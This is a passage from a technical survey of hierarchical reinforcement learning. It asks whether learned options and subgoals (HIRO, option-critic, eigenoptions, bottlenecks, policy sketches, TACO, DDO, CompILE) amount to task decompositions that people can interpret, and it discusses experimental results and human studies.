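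Explore & Exploit matched HIRO on every task except the harder of the two block-pushing tasks, and Switching Ensemble matched it on every task except Ant Push, so at least one flat method did about as well as HIRO on each task. Both flat methods usually did better when an agent kept control for several steps. Separate networks also helped, but they helped the flat methods as much as the hierarchy.

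The random positions matter most for interpretability. A sensible manager in Ant Push would send the robot beside the block first and to the target later. Explore & Exploit has no manager to plan such a sequence, yet it solved the task about as often as HIRO. HIRO's subgoals may still have been sensible, but we can't infer this from its success rate. Meaningful goal coordinates did help in a more limited way, because people had chosen x and y, and visiting scattered positions is a good way to explore a maze.

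Nachum and colleagues cite a similar, older result. In 2008, Jong, Hester and Stone found that options in small grid mazes helped mainly with exploration, and only when people designed them with a lot of knowledge of the task. Most of the remaining benefit came from reusing stored experience, which a flat agent can also do.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, reached a similar conclusion at a much larger scale. Their NetHack agent extends SOL, whose two options pursued score and health. Its upper level can mix rewards for exploring the map, returning to earlier levels, improving armour, eating and gaining experience. After 40 billion steps, the agent outscored both SOL and flat agents.

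To find out whether this agent was better at planning far ahead, Matthews and colleagues varied the discount of its upper level and kept the lower level's at 0.999. An agent with an upper-level discount close to 0.99 still beat a flat agent with a discount of 0.9995. A reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its full value at a discount of 0.99, but for 78% at 0.9995. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from exploration rather than from longer-range planning. This is plausible, but they did not run a test like the shadow-agent one to separate exploration from learning.

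### Options that get stuck

Option-critic reaches the goal in the four-rooms maze faster when it has more options, which looks like evidence that dividing the task helps. Liu and Jing tested this by separately varying the stopping rule, the amount of exploration and the number of options. They trained 350 agents for each combination of settings in five versions of the maze, which differed in how often moves did not go as intended. After training, they froze each agent, turned off random moves within its options and calculated the expected number of steps to the goal, with a limit of 1,000.

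The table shows the averages when the agent lost 1 point for every move. In the last two columns, the agent had to stop its option after every move. In the last column, it also moved randomly 10% of the time during training.

| Options | Learned stopping | Stop after every move | Stop after every move, with random moves in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
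| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Going from one option to eight shortened the journey by about the same amount even when every option had to end after one move. The upper level could still pick the same option many times in a row, so some long stretches of behaviour may have survived, but the agent no longer had to commit to an option for more than one move. The places where options stop therefore don't explain why more options help, even though options in this maze may well tend to stop near doorways, as Bacon and colleagues found.

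The last column points to the real cause, a fault in how each option learns. An option stores a preference w for each move in each cell, and chooses moves with probabilities proportional to e^{w/τ}. In the original settings, the temperature τ is 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.25. When a move with probability p has advantage A, training raises its preference by 0.25 · A · (1 − p) and lowers those of the other moves. Because the preferences are then divided by τ, each advantage is in effect multiplied by 0.25/0.001 = 250.

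Suppose all four moves start with a probability of 25%, and the option tries one that seems to have an advantage of 0.008, about the value lost by wasting a single move in this maze. One update raises that move's probability to 71%. An advantage of 0.032 would raise it to about 99.9%. After that, 1 − p is nearly zero, so more experience of the same move changes almost nothing, and the option almost never tries the alternatives. Because early value estimates are little better than guesses, the option may settle permanently on a bad move.

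Liu and Jing call this *policy necrosis*. An option is necrotic in a cell if it has settled on a move that no optimal policy would make there. They checked the explanation using the original reward, which is given only at the goal. After 500 episodes, they copied each agent and trained both copies for another 500 episodes, making only one copy move at random 10% of the time.

With a single option, the unchanged copies ended up needing 306.7 steps on average, while the copies that had made random moves needed 55.4. The improvement appeared in all 350 pairs. The average improvement shrank to about 86 steps with two options and 10 with four, and with eight options the random moves made the agents about 4 steps slower. Adding options had therefore helped mostly by making up for too little exploration.

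They can do so because different options get stuck in different places. Liu and Jing counted the necrotic cells in a version of the maze that often moved the agent to a random cell. A typical option was necrotic in about 59% of cells, whether the agent had one option or eight. But the share of cells where every option was necrotic fell from 59% with one option to 36.5% with two, 15.5% with four and 3.9% with eight. If eight options failed independently, all of them would fail together in about 1.5% of cells, so the extra options worked much like backups.

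The upper level didn't always use the spare options well. With eight options, it picked a necrotic one in 42.7% of cells even though a good one was available. This is a reason to be cautious about maps that show which option controls which part of a maze. The region an option controls might look like a room or a route, but its boundaries could depend on where the option happened to learn a good move early in training.

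### Why learned stopping added so little

Liu and Jing also prove two results about the rule that option-critic's termination training moves towards. Under this rule, an option continues only if continuing looks strictly better than letting the upper level choose again.

The first result, called vacuity, applies when the upper level always picks the option with the highest estimated value and the stopping rule uses the same estimates. An option's advantage is never positive in this case, so the rule stops the current option at every step. The agent behaves exactly like one that has to stop after every move, so learning when to stop provides no benefit.

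The second result applies when the upper level and the stopping rule use different estimates. Suppose the upper level adds a bonus to rarely tried options to encourage exploration, but the stopping rule leaves the bonus out. The stopping rule can then block the exploration. In the paper's example, a good option gives a reward of 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, while a bad option always gives 1/2. The agent tries the good option twice at the start. With probability 1/16 it gets 0 both times, so it estimates the good option's value as 0. If the agent is now running the bad option, the bonus will eventually lead the upper level to favour the good one, but the stopping rule compares 1/2 with 0 and never ends the bad option. The agent therefore receives, on average, 1/4 less per step than the good option would give.

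*Regret* is the expected reward an agent loses compared with always making the best choice. In this example, regret under the learned rule's ideal form is at least (T − 2)/64 after T steps, so it grows in proportion to time. An agent that stops after every step has regret of at most 64 ln T + 2.2, which grows much more slowly. After a million steps, these bounds are about 15,600 and 890. They guarantee that the agent that stops after every step has lower regret only after about 44,000 steps, although the difference may appear sooner.

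This is a worst case. Liu and Jing also give an example where the current option is the best one, and the stopping rule saves reward by preventing pointless exploration. Their proof uses a particular exploration bonus in a single-state problem, whereas the original option-critic chooses an option at random 10% of the time. Still, results with the original reward fit the idea that the rule hurts performance when there is more to explore. Measured by average steps late in training, learned stopping did 12–24% better than compulsory stopping with two options, about the same with four, and 11–37% worse with eight.

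Most of the evidence comes from one small maze and from settings that make getting stuck especially likely. Liu and Jing also trained neural networks in two continuous versions of the maze, where the effect of learned stopping was inconclusive. With eight options, learned stopping appeared 29% better in one version and 16% worse in the other, but both margins of error included zero effect. The findings about exploration held up better. With one option, the basic agents nearly always ran out of time, averaging 977 and 970 steps, and random moves reduced these averages to 299 and 250. One version used a temperature of 0.5, so agents can fail this way even without the extreme temperature of 0.001.

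The theorems cover only stopping rules trained to maximise return. They leave open whether adding a deliberation cost or training options to stop in predictable places could improve performance.

### Scores without meaning

These experiments show how an agent can benefit from a hierarchy without dividing its task in a way that makes sense to a person. A higher score could come from better exploration, multi-step rewards, or redundant options that compensate for one another's errors, so it is not evidence of a meaningful decomposition.

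In the 2026 version of their paper, Henaff and colleagues also tested SOL with option rewards that the agent learned for itself. One option kept the task's reward, and the others earned reward for visiting states from which a classifier could tell which option was running. In two small test games, this agent learned more slowly than the agent with hand-written rewards but ended up with about the same score, even though "be recognisable as option 2" has almost no meaning as a subgoal and "recover health" has a clear one.

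Some tasks may still require an agent to find real structure. *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options* (2017) describes simple problems in which learning with options has provably much lower regret than learning with single actions. But Klissarov and colleagues note that an agent without a suitable hierarchy has to discover one, which takes computation and perhaps extra practice. They argue that this makes sense only if the agent benefits enough later to make up for it, which suggests studying very long tasks and agents that move from one task to another.

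### Very long tasks

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, trained agents only on recorded behaviour, using up to a billion steps per task. The tasks included guiding a simulated humanoid through a giant maze and moving eight cubes with a robot arm. All four standard flat methods they tested failed completely with the eight cubes, and using larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, did not solve the problem.

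They identify two difficulties. When an agent learns each value estimate from the next, errors build up over thousands of steps. Choosing the next action also becomes harder when the goal is far away. Multi-step rewards reduce the first problem without a hierarchy, and they helped on many tasks, but with the eight cubes, agents never succeeded unless an upper level set intermediate targets.

This is better evidence that splitting up a task can matter, but the split need not follow stages that a person would recognise. In Park and colleagues' method, SHARSA, the upper level learns to propose the state that a recorded trajectory reached a fixed number of steps later. In the cube tasks, that state could easily come halfway through lifting a cube.

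Newer flat methods have also weakened the case for hierarchy in mazes. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) found that three flat methods failed almost completely in two giant mazes, while its hierarchical method reached 33% success in the humanoid maze. But *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) reports the following success rates with larger sets of recorded behaviour. DCRL and IQL are flat methods.

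| Task | DCRL | IQL | HIQL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze, three goals | 91–97% | 0–3% | 12–38% | 23–46% |
| Four cubes, one goal | 25% | 63% | 69% | 77% |

The hierarchical methods did best with the cubes, but IQL did nearly as well. An agent can succeed in a very long maze without subgoals, and whether hierarchy appears necessary can depend on which flat method researchers compare it with.

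### Moving to a new task

Nachum and colleagues did not test transfer, where they note that hierarchy might help more. Zhang and Whiteson (2019), in *DAC*, compared an agent that learned four options with PPO, a standard flat method. When the agents trained on one robot task throughout, the two did about equally well on three of four tasks. Zhang and Whiteson also switched agents to a related task halfway through training, for example from running forwards to running backwards. After the switch, the agent with options clearly beat all the others in three of six pairs of tasks and was among the best in the rest.

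Some of its options were easy to describe. In the running task, a simulated cheetah used one option mainly while it was off the ground, and used it the same way when it had to run backwards. Another option came to specialise in pushing backwards with one leg. We would hope to see a meaningful option reused across tasks like this, but these descriptions come from one episode of each task.

Options can transfer well without being meaningful. *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer* (2026) compared several kinds of options in agents that had to adapt to a changed task. Options derived from the overall shape of the environment worked best, but random options were only slightly worse. A third kind did much worse because each option could start in only one state, so the agent could rarely use it. To show that transfer depends on a good decomposition, researchers would need to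 compare learned options with both a flat agent and random options that can start in as many states.

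## Subgoals taken from the shape of the environment: bottlenecks and eigenoptions

Some methods find subgoals in the shape of the environment, which they represent as a graph with a node for every state and an edge for every possible move. Most ignore the reward, so the same subgoals can serve many tasks. Many look for a *bottleneck*, a state that links two densely connected regions, such as a doorway. These methods search for bottlenecks directly, whereas option-critic's options only tended to stop near doorways.

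A graph of six states is enough to compare the main methods. It consists of two triangles and a single edge between them.

```
1       5
| \   / |
|  3-4  |
| /   \ |
2       6
```

States 3 and 4 are the two ends of the bridge. The other four states are corners.

### Three ways to find the bridge

One approach, from McGovern and Barto (2001), looks for states with high *diverse density*, which are states that appear in many successful journeys and in few or no failed ones. If the agent starts at 1 or 2 and has to reach 5 or 6, every successful journey includes 3 and 4. But if it always starts at 1 and ends at 5, every successful journey includes 1 and 5 as well, so the designer has to exclude the areas around the start and the goal by hand. An agent that crosses the bridge and then runs out of time also counts as a failure, which can lower the bridge's diverse density even though crossing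 it was correct.

Menache, Mannor and Shimkin (2002), in *Q-Cut*, instead split the graph where the fewest edges connect the two sides, and use the states along the border as subgoals. Separating the triangles requires cutting only one edge, compared with two for separating a single corner from the rest. Cutting off a dead end with only one edge would also require just one cut, so a practical method also has to consider how large the two sides are.

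Simsek and Barto (2009) base their method on *betweenness centrality*, which measures how often a state lies on the shortest paths between other states:

b(v) = Σ_{s,t} σ_st(v) / σ_st

Here σ_st is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σ_st(v) is the number that pass through v. In the two triangles, each pair of states has one shortest path. State 3 lies on the six that link 1 or 2 with 4, 5 or 6. State 4 also lies on six, and the other four states lie on none. Simsek and Barto weight the paths by their cost and choose states that score higher than those around them.

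All three methods place a subgoal at the bridge. This subgoal has a definite condition for success, and a person could call it "the crossing" and predict roughly where the agent will go.

### Eigenoptions climb past the bridge

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of graph but get different subgoals. They start from the graph Laplacian, a matrix L = D − A. A has a 1 for each pair of states joined by an edge and a 0 for every other pair. D lists the number of edges at each state on its diagonal. Multiplying L by a list of numbers, one per state, gives each state the sum of the differences between its number and its neighbours' numbers.

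An *eigenvector* of L is a list e that this multiplication only rescales, so that Le = λe. The number λ is its eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives every state the same number. The second eigenvalue of the two triangles is about 0.44, with the eigenvector

e = (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1)

At state 1, for example, the differences are 1 − 1 and 1 − 0.56, which add up to 0.44. Among all lists of the same overall size that sum to zero, this one has the smallest sum of squared differences between neighbours. Its numbers are therefore similar within each triangle and change most across the bridge.

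Machado and colleagues turn each eigenvector into an intrinsic reward, which they call an *eigenpurpose*:

r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

The agent earns reward by moving to states with higher values in e. An *eigenoption* follows the best policy for this reward and stops when it can gain no more. From state 6, the agent moves to 4, then 3, then 1 or 2, earning 0.44, 1.12 and 0.44. Crossing the bridge from 4 to 3 earns the most, but the agent continues to a far corner because that step also earns reward. Reversing the signs of e gives a second option that ends at 5 or 6.

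The experiments use a normalised Laplacian, which adjusts for how many edges each state has. For the two triangles, this changes 0.56 to 0.72, but the options still end in the same states. The third eigenvector of the normalised version is about (−1, −1, 1.63, 1.63, −1, −1), so an option that climbs it does stop at the bridge. Similarly, in four rooms, the fifth eigenoption is the first to end at the entrance to a doorway.

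Eigenoptions can still be easy to name. In an open square room, some lead to corners, and in an I-shaped maze, some lead down a corridor. But later eigenvectors rise and fall more often across the map, so their options tend to be shorter and may end at any of several separate peaks. "Go to the nearest peak of the twentieth eigenvector" has an exact test for success, but most people couldn't predict a route from that description.

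Machado and colleagues also describe a version that doesn't require the agent to know the graph in advance. The agent records each new transition as a row, with −1 for the state it left and +1 for the state it entered. The two triangles give 14 rows, one for each direction along each edge. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition then recovers the eigenvectors of L from these rows.

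Later versions start from the *successor representation*, which gives the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. If the agent moves at random, the representation's eigenvectors match those of another normalised Laplacian, so the leading option in the two triangles still ends in a far corner. Deep versions train neural networks to estimate these quantities from images, because an agent can't list every screen. A person then has to work out what the learned features represent as well as where the option leads.

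### Recognisable places and useful exploration

Bottlenecks are waypoints that people recognise, while eigenoptions help an agent explore. Machado and colleagues measure exploration by *diffusion time*, the expected number of steps an agent acting at random takes to get from one randomly chosen state to another.

The table gives diffusion times for the two triangles. The agent is equally likely to choose any available move or option, and a state counts as reached even if the agent only passes through it.

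| Options added to the single moves | Diffusion time |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 steps |
| From each corner to the bridge state in the same triangle | 9.2 steps |
| From anywhere to the bridge state in the other triangle | 7.8 steps |
| The two eigenoptions that end in far corners | 5.8 steps |

Taking the agent to the near end of the bridge helps only a little, because from there it crosses a third of the time. The eigenoptions take it across the bridge and into the other triangle.

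In larger environments, doorway options can make exploration worse. Machado and colleagues gave an agent in four rooms one option per room, leading to the nearest doorway, and its diffusion time increased. To reach an outer corner, the agent had to pick many single moves in a row without choosing an option that took it back to a doorway. The first few eigenoptions also increased diffusion time, but adding more made it far lower than with single moves alone.

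These results don't fully separate the effect of the kind of option from the effect of the number of options. Machado and colleagues compared four doorway options with as many as 64 eigenoptions, and a small set of eigenoptions also hurt exploration. But the number of options alone doesn't explain the benefit of eigenoptions. When Machado and colleagues added options that led to randomly chosen states, most of the 24 sequences they tried increased diffusion time by several orders of magnitude, until the agent had options leading almost everywhere.

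They also tested how quickly an agent learned to reach a goal. The agent gathered experience by choosing randomly among moves and options, and used it to learn the values of single moves. It usually did best with 64 eigenoptions. These clearly beat doorway options when the goal was far from a doorway, but the gap was smaller when the goal was close to one.

*Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy* (Solway, Diuk and colleagues, 2014) reports a seemingly opposite result. In its maze of rooms, agents with options leading to doorways learned a route much faster than agents without options, while those with options leading to corners learned much more slowly. But these agents learned when to use each option, and the route to the goal ran through doorways. A doorway is a useful target for an agent that already has a distant goal, but an agent that chooses options at random can spend too much time there.

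The 64 eigenoptions would also be hard for a person to follow, even if each had a sensible name. Machado and colleagues extended the method to Atari games, using the 1,024 bits of the game's memory as input, and examined all 1,024 resulting options. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, some options led to particular lanes. In Montezuma's Revenge, some led to stairs, ropes and doors, much like subgoals that other researchers had chosen by hand. Recognisable options can therefore appear without any reward from the game. But the researchers picked these examples after looking at the full set, so we can't infer much from them about how readable a typical option would be.

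### Where people put their subgoals

Solway and colleagues also proposed that the best division of a task, for an agent that will face many tasks in the same environment, is the one that allows the shortest description of all the solutions. A choice among n alternatives takes log₂ n bits to describe, and the agent can write a part that solutions share once, as an option, and reuse it. The same division minimises the geometric mean of the number of attempts the agent needs to find a solution by trial and error.

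Each option also adds bits, because it gives the upper level one more alternative to choose from. In the two triangles, describing the moves on all 30 shortest paths, counting both directions, takes about 74 bits without options and about 83 bits with one option for crossing in each direction, so the graph is too small to be worth dividing. In the larger maze of rooms, options save more bits than they add, and the best division separates the rooms at the doorways.

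To test whether people divide tasks in the same way, Solway and colleagues taught 40 participants the layout of a small town with ten locations, showing them only which locations were neighbours and never a map. Every location had three neighbours, so participants could not identify the two at the bottleneck by counting connections. Participants then chose where to put a bus stop, which they could travel to from anywhere during later deliveries. After an adjustment for chance, they chose a bottleneck location first 4.4 times as often as the others. If that is a rate per location, about half of the participants chose a bottleneck first.

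The bus stop encouraged people to look for a central place, so the next two experiments left it out. In one, ten participants named locations on a route and tended to name the bottleneck first. In the other, 21 participants were quicker to judge correctly whether a location lay on the shortest path when that location was a bottleneck.

The fourth experiment used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between pegs. Under the theory, the puzzle has three regions, one for each position of the largest disk. Some problems had two equally short solutions, one crossing between regions once and the other twice. Of 35 participants, 17 more often took the route with one crossing, and 7 more often took the other. This extends the result beyond navigation, though fewer than half of the participants showed the preference.

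These graphs had obvious bottlenecks, so several theories could explain the choices. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) ran a stricter test with 806 people and 30 eight-state graphs, many without a clear division. They asked participants which location they would visit on the way, which they would set as a subgoal, and which they would choose for instant teleportation. Betweenness centrality best predicted the answers to all three questions, ahead of Solway and colleagues' description-length theory, a graph-cut method, and Correa and colleagues' own theory, in which people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed to search for a route.

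Betweenness is therefore a reasonable first guess at which places people will call subgoals. It is less clear how much those places guide people's behaviour. When several routes were equally short, 75.4% of the routes participants took fitted the subgoal they later chose, against 70.5% expected by chance. Correa and colleagues note that the two measurements were minutes apart, which probably weakened the link. Even so, the subgoal a person reports may not explain the route they took.

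People's divisions also depend on the tasks they have faced. Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), in *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, used some graphs whose shape favoured no particular grouping of states. The tasks participants practised still affected how they grouped the states, and sometimes led them to take worse routes on new tasks. Rewards affected the groupings too. A method that looks only at the graph would miss both influences.

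A learner may develop this preference for central places without calculating betweenness. Li and McClelland (2025), in *Learning to Decompose*, trained small neural networks to produce shortest paths, including on the 30 graphs from the 2023 study. Equally short paths appeared equally often in training, but the networks chose paths through states with high betweenness more often than chance. The preference was strongest early in training, and it did not appear in networks that learned random walks.

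Li and McClelland's result is relevant to underdetermination because the networks favoured some solutions over others that were just as good. States with high betweenness appear in the solutions to many different problems, so a network can learn to favour them in general. However, the effect was small, and the networks were trained only on correct shortest paths, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error starts with much worse examples.

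### Large graphs and misleading doorways

Computing exact betweenness requires finding shortest paths across the whole graph, which is feasible for a maze but not for a game with more possible screens than an agent could ever visit. Simsek, Wolfe and Barto (2005), in *Identifying useful subgoals in reinforcement learning by local graph partitioning*, reduce the computation by building small graphs from the agent's most recent experience and partitioning those instead. But gaps in the agent's experience can create false bottlenecks. If the agent has found only one of three doors between two rooms, the graph contains only one way through.

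The answer also depends on what counts as a state. Suppose a robot in the four-rooms grid also senses its battery level, which has ten possible readings. Each doorway then becomes ten states, and the paths through it are spread among them. A person would still see one doorway, but a method that scores individual states might not identify it as a bottleneck.

A real bottleneck can also be irrelevant to the current task. The bridge has the highest betweenness in the graph, but if the agent starts at state 1 and the goal is state 2, crossing it only wastes moves. Diverse density avoids some of these mistakes by using successful journeys, but it can't start until the agent has succeeded. Methods that ignore the reward can start at once, but they may propose doorways to rooms the agent never needs to enter.

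In other tasks, the important steps are conditions that hold in many states, rather than places. An agent that has to make a pickaxe might need wood and stone, which it can collect in either order and from many locations. No single state between the start and the finish lies on every successful path, but every successful path meets the condition "has wood" at some point.

### Subgoals in a causal graph

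In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) use conditions like this as subgoals and learn how these subgoals depend on one another. In their pickaxe example, the agent first learns to collect wood and stone. It then picks something it can already obtain, such as stone, collects it and acts at random to see what else becomes possible. After many trials, the agent builds a graph with arrows from wood and stone to the pickaxe. Each arrow means that the first subgoal directly helps to make the second achievable.

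The agent uses this graph to decide which subgoals to explore next. One of its measures is the expected causal effect of a set of subgoals A on the final goal:

E[X_n | do(X_A = 1), do(X_B = 0)] − E[X_n | do(X_A = 0), do(X_B = 0)]

X_n is 1 if the agent has achieved the final goal by a chosen later time, and 0 otherwise. The notation do(X_A = 1) means that the agent makes every subgoal in set A true, while do(X_B = 0) keeps every subgoal in set B false. If A is stone and B is wood, the effect is zero, because the agent can't make a pickaxe without wood. If A contains both materials and B is empty, the effect can be as high as 1.

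In simulated graphs and a task based on Minecraft, this method needed less training than the earlier methods Khorasani and colleagues compared it with. But the researchers supplied much of what makes the subgoals readable. They gave the agent a separate variable for each relevant part of the environment, such as its position or the amount of wood it has. They also specified which variables are resources, what value counts as having obtained each one, and which resource is the final goal. The theory also assumes that a subgoal stays achieved, which would be false if making the pickaxe used up the wood.

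"Get wood" is therefore a clear subgoal before training begins. The agent discovers that it needs wood to make a pickaxe, and a person can check this by taking the wood away.

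## Policy sketches and demonstrations: small amounts of human labelling

Khorasani and colleagues defined "get wood" for their agent in advance. In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) tested whether it is enough for a person to supply only the words. Each task comes with a *policy sketch*, an ordered list of symbols such as "get wood, use toolshed". The agent isn't told what the symbols mean and gets no reward for completing individual steps.

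The agent has one sub-policy for each symbol. At every step, the active sub-policy picks either an ordinary action or a STOP action, which passes control to the sub-policy for the next symbol. The sketch replaces the upper level, so the agent only has to learn how to carry out each symbol and when to stop.

Training maximises the reward summed over all tasks. The gradient for symbol b's sub-policy is

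Σ_τ Σ_i ∇ log π_b(a_i | s_i) · (q_i − c_τ(s_i))

The first sum covers every task τ whose sketch contains b, and the second covers the steps at which b's sub-policy chose the actions. The term q_i is the return the agent obtained from step i onwards, and c_τ is a critic's estimate of that return. Each task has its own critic because the same situation can lead to different returns in different tasks. The agent starts with the shortest sketches and moves on to longer ones when it earns at least 80% of the maximum reward on every current task.

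### How overlapping sketches fix a meaning

Two of the tasks are in a crafting game similar to Minecraft:

- Make a plank: get wood, use toolshed
- Make a stick: get wood, use workbench

If making planks were the only task, the reward would not determine how the two sub-policies divide the work. The "get wood" sub-policy could collect the wood, take it to the toolshed and make the plank, and "use toolshed" could do nothing. But the agent also uses "get wood" when it makes a stick, and the sub-policy's input doesn't include the task. If "get wood" always made a plank, the agent would have to fetch more wood for the stick, which would delay the reward and lower the return.

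These two tasks still allow another odd division. "Get wood" could stop immediately, and "use toolshed" and "use workbench" could each begin by fetching wood. A third task, making rope, has the sketch "get grass, use toolshed". If "get wood" and "get grass" both stopped immediately, "use toolshed" would start from the same situation in both tasks, with nothing to indicate which material to fetch.

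Each new combination of symbols narrows the range of behaviours a sub-policy could learn, but does not narrow it to one. The "get wood" sub-policy could still stop beside the wood and leave the next sub-policy to pick it up. The English words have no effect on training, which would be the same if every sketch had "symbol 1" in place of "get wood". The name fits the behaviour because the people who wrote the sketches used it consistently.

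### Tests on new sketches

The table shows how often agents completed tasks in the crafting game. A dash means that the test did not apply to that agent.

| Agent | Training tasks | New tasks with a sketch | New tasks without a sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sub-policy per symbol | 89% | 77% | 76% |
| One policy that receives the whole sketch as input | 49% | 1% | – |
| A separate policy for each task | 44% | – | 1% |
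| Option-critic | 47% | – | 42% |

The second agent had the same sketches as the first but did far worse, so the benefit comes from sharing sub-policies, not just from the extra information.

Andreas and colleagues left two tasks out of training, making a bed and making an axe. When given a sketch for one of these tasks, the agent ran the sub-policies in the listed order with no further learning. This is good evidence that the names are meaningful, since a person who knew only the names could write a new sequence and usually get the intended result. However, only the bed needed a new sequence, because the axe sketch matches the first four steps of the sketch for getting a gem, a training task. Without a sketch, the agent had to learn which sub-policies to use and in what order.

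The other two environments were a maze and a narrow, winding path. In the maze, sketches listed the directions to take from room to room, and the agent had to work out how to find keys and open doors. On the path, a four-legged robot followed sketches made of compass directions. In both environments, the agent with one sub-policy per symbol learned faster and earned more reward than the other agents.

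### Matching a sketch to a demonstration

A sketch can also describe a recorded demonstration, listing what happened but not when. Shiarlis, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2018), in *TACO*, train sub-policies to imitate demonstrations and work out at the same time which actions belong to which symbol. They maximise

p(sketch, actions | states) = Σ_ζ p(ζ | states) · Π_t π_{ζ_t}(a_t | s_t)

Each ζ is an alignment that assigns a symbol to every time step, in the order of the sketch. Its probability depends on how likely the sub-policies are to stop where the alignment switches symbols.

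Suppose a demonstration consists of the moves right, right, up, up, and its sketch is "east, north". The switch from "east" to "north" can come after the first, second or third move. Suppose also that "east" currently moves right 90% of the time and up 10%, and "north" does the reverse. Leaving aside the stopping probabilities, switching after the second move has a likelihood of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and the other two alignments have likelihoods of about 0.07 each. The middle alignment therefore gets 82% of the weight in the next update, which makes the two sub-policies more distinct.

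The sketch also prevents option collapse. A four-symbol sketch requires exactly three switches, so the agent can't switch at every step or use one sub-policy throughout. In one task, a robot arm enters a PIN on a keypad, and a four-digit demonstration lasts about 200 steps. Three switches can be placed in about 1.3 million ways, compared with 10²⁰⁰ ways to assign one of ten sub-policies to every step.

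TACO assigned the correct symbol to about 95% of time steps in a navigation task and in the crafting game, and to about 99% in the PIN task. A comparison method that aligned the sketches first and trained the sub-policies afterwards labelled at most 57% correctly in the crafting game. It never completed a PIN when the arm's input was its joint angles and distances to the keys. With at least 1,000 demonstrations, TACO entered new five-digit PINs more reliably than an agent trained with the exact switching times, although both were trained only on four-digit PINs. Shiarlis and colleagues suggest that considering many alignments kept the sub-policies from overfitting.

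### Demonstrations without labels

Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, remove the sketch as well. Their method, Discovery of Deep Options (DDO), receives only demonstrations and the number of options to find. It maximises

log P(ξ) = log Σ_ζ P(ζ, ξ)

Here ξ is a demonstration and ζ is a possible hidden sequence of options and stopping points. TACO sums over the alignments of one known sketch, while DDO sums over every sequence of options.

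In a four-room maze, DDO first found four options, two for moving between the upper and lower rooms and two for moving from side to side. It then combined these into four higher-level options, each leading to a particular room. Few learned hierarchies are this easy to interpret. The small size of the networks may have helped, since a single hidden layer of two units limited how much one option could do.

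Fox and colleagues also used recordings of eight surgeons who passed needles, sutured and tied knots with a surgical robot. For 72% of the option boundaries, experts had marked exactly one boundary within a 300-millisecond window, compared with 14% for random guesses. This suggests that DDO found some of the structure experts see. But the measure doesn't count expert boundaries that DDO missed, or show that the same option always covers the same activity.

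### Collapse without a reward

Deshpande, Harshavardhan and Ravindran (2018) later reported less encouraging results for DDO in *Discovering hierarchies using Imitation Learning from hierarchy aware policies*. In four rooms, most options ran for only one or two steps. The average termination probabilities of six options ranged from 0.24 to 0.81, which, if constant, would give average durations of about four steps and just over one step. Several options were also nearly identical, and an agent learned faster without them. In the Atari games Pong and Krull, they judged at most three options per game useful, out of 10 and 20. Most of the others moved rapidly back and forth between states.

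One attempted repair, multiplying the termination probabilities by a number below 1, raised the share of time the agent used options from 42% to as much as 68%, but slightly reduced performance. Another, rewarding differences between options, raised their median length from about one step to six, but too large a reward brought it back to one.

Deshpande and colleagues also wrote options by hand, trained an expert that used them, and applied DDO to the expert's behaviour. DDO imitated this expert more closely than it had imitated an expert without options. But the options it learned looked little like the handwritten ones, so accurate imitation is weak evidence that a method has recovered the options behind the behaviour.

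Option collapse can therefore happen in imitation as well as in reward maximisation. The experts in this analysis were algorithms, but DDO's objective uses only the recorded states and actions, so it has the same weakness when people provide them. Variation between human demonstrations may add a further difficulty. *Offline Discovery of Interpretable Skills from Multi-Task Trajectories* (2026) reports considerable variation within the same subtask, although the centres of its discovered groups were well separated.

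### Supplying the number of parts

Kipf, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CompILE*, divide each demonstration into at most M segments and give each segment a code z, which selects a sub-policy. Their model of the actions is

p(a | s) = Σ_{b,z} Π_i [ p(b_i | b_{i−1}) · p(z_i) · Π_{t in segment i} π(a_t | s_t, z_i) ]

The b's are the segment boundaries. The term p(b_i | b_{i−1}) favours segments of about three steps over single-step segments or one segment for the whole demonstration. *Bayesian Nonparametrics for Offline Skill Discovery* (2022) points out that the model draws a segment's length when the segment starts, whereas an ordinary option's termination is decided at each step.

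In one test, a simulated arm touched three coloured spheres in turn. The table shows how often the method placed a boundary at exactly the right step, depending on what people had supplied during training.

| Supplied during training | Exact boundaries |
|---|---|
| Three segments, with a label for each | 99.5% |
| Three segments, the correct number | 62.0% |
| Four segments | 53.4% |
| Five segments | 29.8% |

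Segment labels were almost as useful as the boundaries themselves, which gave 99.8%. An incorrect number of segments made the results much worse, though some misplaced boundaries were only one step off. Kipf and colleagues found that the model often put unneeded boundaries at the end of a demonstration but sometimes split a real segment.

Correct boundaries don't guarantee that the codes mean what a person expects. In a grid game where the agent picked up objects in sequence, the method reliably found where one pickup ended and the next began. The task lists specified types of object, such as a heart, but the codes mostly stood for locations. Someone who saw a code's sub-policy pick up a heart might label the code "get the heart", then find that the sub-policy still went to the same part of the grid after the heart had moved.

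### The shortest description

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Options via Compression*, do not need to know the number of segments. They start from the observation that one skill per action and one skill per demonstration can both reproduce the data perfectly. Their method, LOVE, therefore looks for skills that reproduce the demonstrations to a set standard while minimising

n_s · H(z)

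Here n_s is the average number of skills in a demonstration, and H(z) is the entropy of the choice of skill, which is the average number of bits needed to name a skill.

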